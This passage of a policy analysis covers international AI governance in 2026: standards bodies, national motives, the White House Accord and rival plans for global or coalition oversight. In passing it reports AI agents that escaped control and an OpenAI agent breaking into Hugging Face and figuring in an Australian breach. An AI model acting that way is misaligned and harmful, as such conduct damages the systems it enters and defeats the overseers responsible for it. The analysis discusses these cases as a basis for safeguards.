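The committees are therefore neutral only in that rivals with competing national interests still consider their procedure worth using, even after a defeat like WAPI's. That procedure should work better for measurement methods than for limits on models, because an American and a Chinese expert can agree on how to count an agent's successful attacks while their governments disagree about how many are too many. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) similarly recommends that participation depend on the subject, with the widest participation for work such as shared methods for interpreting what happens inside models.

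Slowness may be a greater obstacle than rivalry. A committee that takes three years to agree on a test may finish when models can already pass it easily. It could instead standardise practices that change more slowly, such as how testers record an agent's actions or report its computing budget, and let the institutes update the tasks.

Companies may set standards before the international bodies do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are considering a self-regulatory body for AI safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They reportedly want to model it on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Three companies could agree on a test much faster than 35 national bodies. But all three are American and would write the test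 for their own products, so Chinese regulators would have little reason to trust it, and European ones might want to check it themselves.

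## Why governments write their own AI rules, and whether it does harm

Standards committees can work out how to test a model, but governments decide whether anyone must test it and who sees the results. Most governments want to keep making those decisions themselves. American officials reject any global authority over AI, while Chinese officials call for global governance and are building their own organisation. Many smaller countries want common rules, largely because they have little influence over foreign developers. Whether separate national rules do harm depends mainly on whether safety information can cross borders without common rules.

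### Motives that look alike

A government could insist on its own rules for six reasons: security and secrecy, industrial advantage, differing public values, domestic politics, distrust of foreign testing, and fear of depending on another country's firms. Official speeches are weak evidence for any of these, because a minister who wants to protect local companies will usually talk about safety or sovereignty. How a government acts when circumstances change is better evidence.

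| Motives that are easy to confuse | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|
| Security or industrial advantage | Whether a restriction ends once agencies have patched their systems |
| Public values or domestic politics | Whether the policy survives a change of government |
| Distrust of foreign testing or fear of dependence | Whether the government relaxes after the foreign tester proves competent |

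### American objections to global control

President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that Americans' representatives would regulate AI for them and that other governments should do the same for their people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as adding that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future.

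Kratsios held this position before the public knew of the Mythos models or the escaped agents, so neither can have caused it. He rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN in September 2025, as Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported, and said much the same in New Delhi in February 2026.

Domestic politics explains the timing better. The Biden administration helped found the network of safety institutes, and its secretary of state chaired a Security Council meeting on AI in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. American policy on global governance changed when a new president took office.

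Industrial advantage helps explain what the administration still wants from other countries. At a session on American AI exports in New Delhi, Kratsios said that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country and that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Much of that technology is American. The American testing centre also lists dominance of international standards among its tasks, which suggests that the government does not oppose all common rules on principle.

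Security explains the 2 June order on early access to new models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST, which measures models, only a consultative role. The only evaluative purpose it gives for the 30 days of access is identifying which models the scheme covers. This makes sense if the government mainly wants time to protect its own systems. The reported request to keep new models from Britain seems to have lasted only weeks, which also fits a security motive, although British lobbying may have shortened it.

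### The White House Accord

The United States has an oversight programme, but it leaves most of the work to companies. On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor then assesses it. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

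The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law.

The accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies no single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Two American companies could therefore pass audits that nobody can compare, even before foreign rules complicate matters. None of the four measures involves sending a report to a foreign government.

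### Europe's values and Europe's companies

The EU warned a UN meeting in July against a race to the bottom "whereby technological advances are pursued at any cost", and asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so public values are a natural explanation for it.

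The EU's actions in 2026 complicate this explanation. Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months, while the Commission began enforcing the duties on frontier developers on schedule. The EU had a practical reason to treat the two groups differently, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and frontier developers already had the Code of Practice to follow. But the delay helped many European companies, whereas most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a sceptic could conclude that Europe relaxes its values when they cost European firms money. That argument will be much stronger if the EU postpones the high-risk duties again after the standards are finished.

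Distrust of another country's testing is hard to find in these governments' public statements. Even the American official who explained the request about Britain did not criticise AISI's work. Fear of dependence is easier to find. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models. Global Times reports that he also wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies. His complaint was about companies rather than foreign testers.

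### China's two messages

On 15 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said no country or company could find effective solutions alone. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China wanted the UN to play the main role in governing AI. Chinese authorities had just issued a third version of their national safety framework, which classifies risks and recommends safeguards.

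Two days earlier the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an article with a different emphasis, calling for tighter government supervision of AI to protect political stability. He gave Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats to cybersecurity and warned that Chinese people who used foreign models could leak sensitive information, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. His article combines three of the six motives: security, a distinctive view of public order, and fear of foreign firms.

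The two messages are compatible if China wants the UN to agree on principles while Chinese agencies keep control at home. Russia openly takes a similar view. Its representative told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that dialogue should be between governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China also risks little by supporting the UN while the United States is certain to block any strong UN authority. Letting foreign testers examine an unreleased Chinese model, or reporting Chinese laboratories' accidents to an international body, would be better evidence of China's sincerity.

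China is building a separate institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the proposal in 2025 alongside training projects that help other countries use AI. In July 2026, a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models, which could one day produce shared test results.

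China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that exclusive technology groups would fragment technical standards, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. This is a fair criticism of some American policies, but it applies equally to China's vulnerability database, which foreigners cannot use.

### Countries that depend on others

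The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. A small government can write its own rules, but it will probably have to ask a foreign company or agency what a model can do.

Leaders and ministers of twenty such countries responded on 21 September with a joint statement, which appears in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Some reports count 22 countries because there are 22 signatures, but these include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate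 standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Canada also signed the call, but when reporters asked its AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether the country was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots. He also mentioned the $150 million Canada is investing in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A minister can do more about chatbots at home than about an agent in California, and voters are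 more likely to notice action on chatbots.

Many governments seem to worry more about being left behind than about losing control of AI models. Consultations for the UN's July meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why China's organisation appeals to countries that want computing power and trained staff as well as protection.

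### What theories of fragmentation predict

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that common international rules depend on agreement among the great powers, by which he means governments with large domestic markets. If the great powers agree but other countries object, a smaller club can enforce the rules. If the great powers disagree, they promote rival standards or sign common ones that nobody enforces.

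Drezner's great powers were the United States and the EU. For frontier AI, China is arguably one too, because of its computing power and its developers. His theory fits the record fairly well, since the American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident line, where their interests overlap, but on no common test. It also implies that if the two governments defined a serious incident the same way, other countries would soon copy the definition. A definition that only the UN adopted would matter much less.

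Anu Bradford explains in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how one government's rules can spread without anyone else's agreement. A global company may find it cheaper to follow the EU's strict rules everywhere than to make separate versions of a product. Bradford's conditions for this include a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules and consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere. It must also be hard or expensive for the company to treat regions differently.

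The events of June 2026 illustrate that last condition, though with a US order instead of an EU rule. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so an order about foreigners shut down two of its models for everyone. But a developer that offers a model only to selected organisations can easily leave Europe out, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Brussels effect would also affect how companies behave more than how they share information. A developer could test all its models to a European standard and still send the results only to the EU's AI Office.

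The EU fears a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. An invented example shows when this might happen. Two countries each choose strict or light testing. Each gets a benefit of 4 if both choose strict testing, and 2 if both choose light testing. If only one chooses light testing, it attracts a developer and gets 5, while the other gets 1. Each country does better with light testing whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 1. Both therefore choose light testing and get 2, when they would each have got 4 if both had chosen strict testing.

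Now suppose developers rarely move, so that a country alone in choosing light testing gets 3 instead of 5. A government that expects the other to be strict does best by being strict too, because 4 is more than 3. Reliable information about the other country's testing might then be enough to keep both strict. With the original numbers, information would not be enough, and the two countries would need an enforceable agreement.

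Real AI policy does not clearly match either version. California and New York passed incident laws although many developers are based in the United States and could threaten to leave. But New York narrowed its law before it took effect, and the White House cut its proposed early-access period from 90 days to 30 after companies objected. Domestic lobbying could explain both changes without any competition between jurisdictions.

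Robert Keohane and David Victor, writing about climate change in 2011, use the term "regime complex" for a loosely linked set of institutions without an overall authority, somewhere between one comprehensive system and complete fragmentation. They expect it to develop where governments' interests differ too much for a single treaty. It can be easier to adapt than a treaty, but it can also become incoherent and hard to hold to account.

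AI governance looks much like this. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China deal and the UN's universal processes all moving forward at once. Some governments belong to competing groups. In June, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. They also signed the September statement.

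Frank Biermann, Philipp Pattberg and colleagues distinguished three types of fragmentation in a 2009 article on environmental governance. In synergistic fragmentation, nearly every country belongs to a central institution, and other institutions fit around it. In cooperative fragmentation, the institutions are more loosely linked and some important countries stay outside the central one, but the main rules do not conflict. Conflictive fragmentation, which they consider the most harmful, involves largely separate institutions with conflicting rules and rival groups of governments behind them.

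By this scheme, the safety institutes' work on testing methods is cooperative, because China stays outside it but Chinese and American experts still meet in standards committees. The dispute over who should have authority is much closer to conflictive.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied similar ideas to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a central organisation would have more political weight and save governments from duplicating work. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it might have to choose between strict rules and a large membership. They concluded that a well-designed body could help but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate institutions organised themselves.

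### The case for common global rules

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a new body within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he told Politico that he would leave open whether it should be part of the UN, so that nobody rejected it for that reason alone, the Greek news site Enikos reports. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

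The best argument for a single treaty is that an AI agent can cause harm almost anywhere, so no government can know in advance which country's warning it will need. Linking all 193 UN members through bilateral agreements would take 18,528 of them (193 × 192 / 2). One treaty could replace them all and would include countries that no one would otherwise negotiate with.

The UN already has two institutions that could prepare for this. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. It has 40 members from all five UN regions. In its first report, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's role in providing evidence.

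The panel said more in September, when it published an analysis of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It recommended layers of protection like those in aviation and nuclear power, including activity logs, limits on agents' tools and a way to cut agents off, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The analysis gave every government the same account of a major incident without requiring them to share a law. But the panel did not discover the incident, which the company had disclosed in July.

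The second institution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with all 193 members invited. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later discussion saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

A global treaty would be difficult because the United States, which has most of the developers, has promised to reject it. Governments could weaken the terms until the United States agreed, but the treaty might then require little more than the Convention on Nuclear Safety does. Stubb's own model, the IAEA, also supports a narrower plan, since its members accept a duty to warn one another of accidents but not international control of reactor safety.

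### The case for overlapping national rules

Kratsios defends national rules on grounds of sovereignty. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* makes a more practical case, arguing that fragmentation "is not a failure" and that companies will do better if they learn to work with it. The article covers how banks, hospitals and cities use AI, not frontier safety, where a mistake in one country can do damage in another.

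For frontier models, a stronger argument for separate regimes is that independent regulators are less likely to make the same mistake. European aviation officials added safety measures to the 737 MAX because they stopped relying on American officials. A single global AI regulator could approve a dangerous model for everyone. Separate governments can also try different rules and compare the results, which is useful when nobody knows which rules work, and they can act more quickly than a global body.

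But this argument depends on several competent regulators examining each model, and few countries have even one. Overlap also did not help Australia with the Medicare breach. Australian laws were written for the victims of an attack and a Californian law for much worse disasters, so none of them covered what OpenAI's agent did.

### The case for an American-led group

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes that the United States lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier models and common protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI argues that the US is "well positioned to lead" because of its lead in AI and its place in global networks of finance, trade and defence, according to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. OpenAI would obviously prefer its home government's standards to a foreign regulator's.

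The proposal still has a serious argument behind it. The American government can call developers' executives to a meeting, and it already receives many of their unreleased models. A small group of allies with agreed secrecy rules could share complete test results, including details too dangerous to publish. The FDA's agreement with European drug inspectors shows that such exchanges can work when each side has checked that the other can protect secrets.

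Existing American-led groups have purposes other than exchanging AI test results. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement on AI. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories commit to trusted partnership and stress minerals, energy, chips and economic security. These are the terms of an industrial alliance, so officials would have to build a system for exchanging test results almost from scratch.

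Allies would also have to trust the leader not to cut them off. Britain, one of the closest allies of the United States, lost access to new American models for part of 2026. A written agreement with deadlines and a procedure for suspension would reduce this risk, but the administration would have to accept limits on its discretion. The group would also exclude China, so it would not inform members about accidents in Chinese laboratories.

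### The case for a coalition of middle powers

Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the September statement together, offer a plan that can begin without American or Chinese consent. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has raised with other leaders the related idea of a "technology stability" board to regulate AI.

The signatories could adopt a common incident form among themselves now. Even if a developer says nothing, they can collect evidence from the victims of escaped agents, as Australia could have done with its server logs. Together they make up a large market, and one of them, the EU, can already fine developers. A joint testing body could hire specialists whom Latvia or Kenya could not afford alone.

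The coalition's obvious weakness is its membership. When Lianhe Zaobao reported on the statement, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Only half of the ten members of the safety institutes' network had: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The coalition therefore lacks Britain's AISI, probably the most capable government tester outside the United States. The coalition also needs access to a model to test it, and a developer could withhold access by launching first in other countries.

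Britain may offer a way around this through the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India and the EU. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said AI would be at the centre of the British presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Støre has said he would welcome such an effort from the G20 or the G7. The G20 works by consensus, so the American government could block anything that resembled a global regulator, but a common incident form would have a better chance of being agreed.

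### Can information travel without common rules?

People who hold these four positions disagree about sovereignty and power, but what divides them most is the factual question of whether countries with different AI laws can still exchange useful information. OpenAI warned in its September proposal that differing national rules could fragment evaluations and reporting. If that is right, governments will have reports they cannot compare, even if they are willing to share them. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Kratsios instead wants international cooperation to focus on exchanging best practices, which makes sense only if such exchanges are useful between countries whose laws differ.

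The disagreement is partly about what "common rules" means. The term can mean common limits on models or common ways of reporting about them, and governments can agree on reporting without agreeing on limits. Bengio's shared mechanism would need only an agreement on reporting. Sam Altman's proposal, in the same Security Council meeting, for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share information about new threats would also need only that. The institution in the September statement would need more, because someone would have to set the capability thresholds that trigger a meeting of states.

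The American position leaves some room for common reporting. The administration agreed on an incident line with China the same week it rejected global governance at the UN, so it objects more to outside authority than to exchanging information. But reporting rules are not easy to agree on either. In May 2026, G7 officials updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies describe how they manage AI risks. Leaders discussed incident sharing at their summit in June, but according to Tanner and colleagues, their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

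A trial of common reporting would help show whether differing national rules keep countries from sharing information about AI incidents. Several countries would keep their own limits on models but adopt the same incident form and deadline. If usable reports then began to cross borders, the case for a global regulator would have to rest on something other than information sharing. If reports still failed to arrive, differing rules would not have been the main obstacle, and it would make more sense to examine what governments and companies gain by withholding them.
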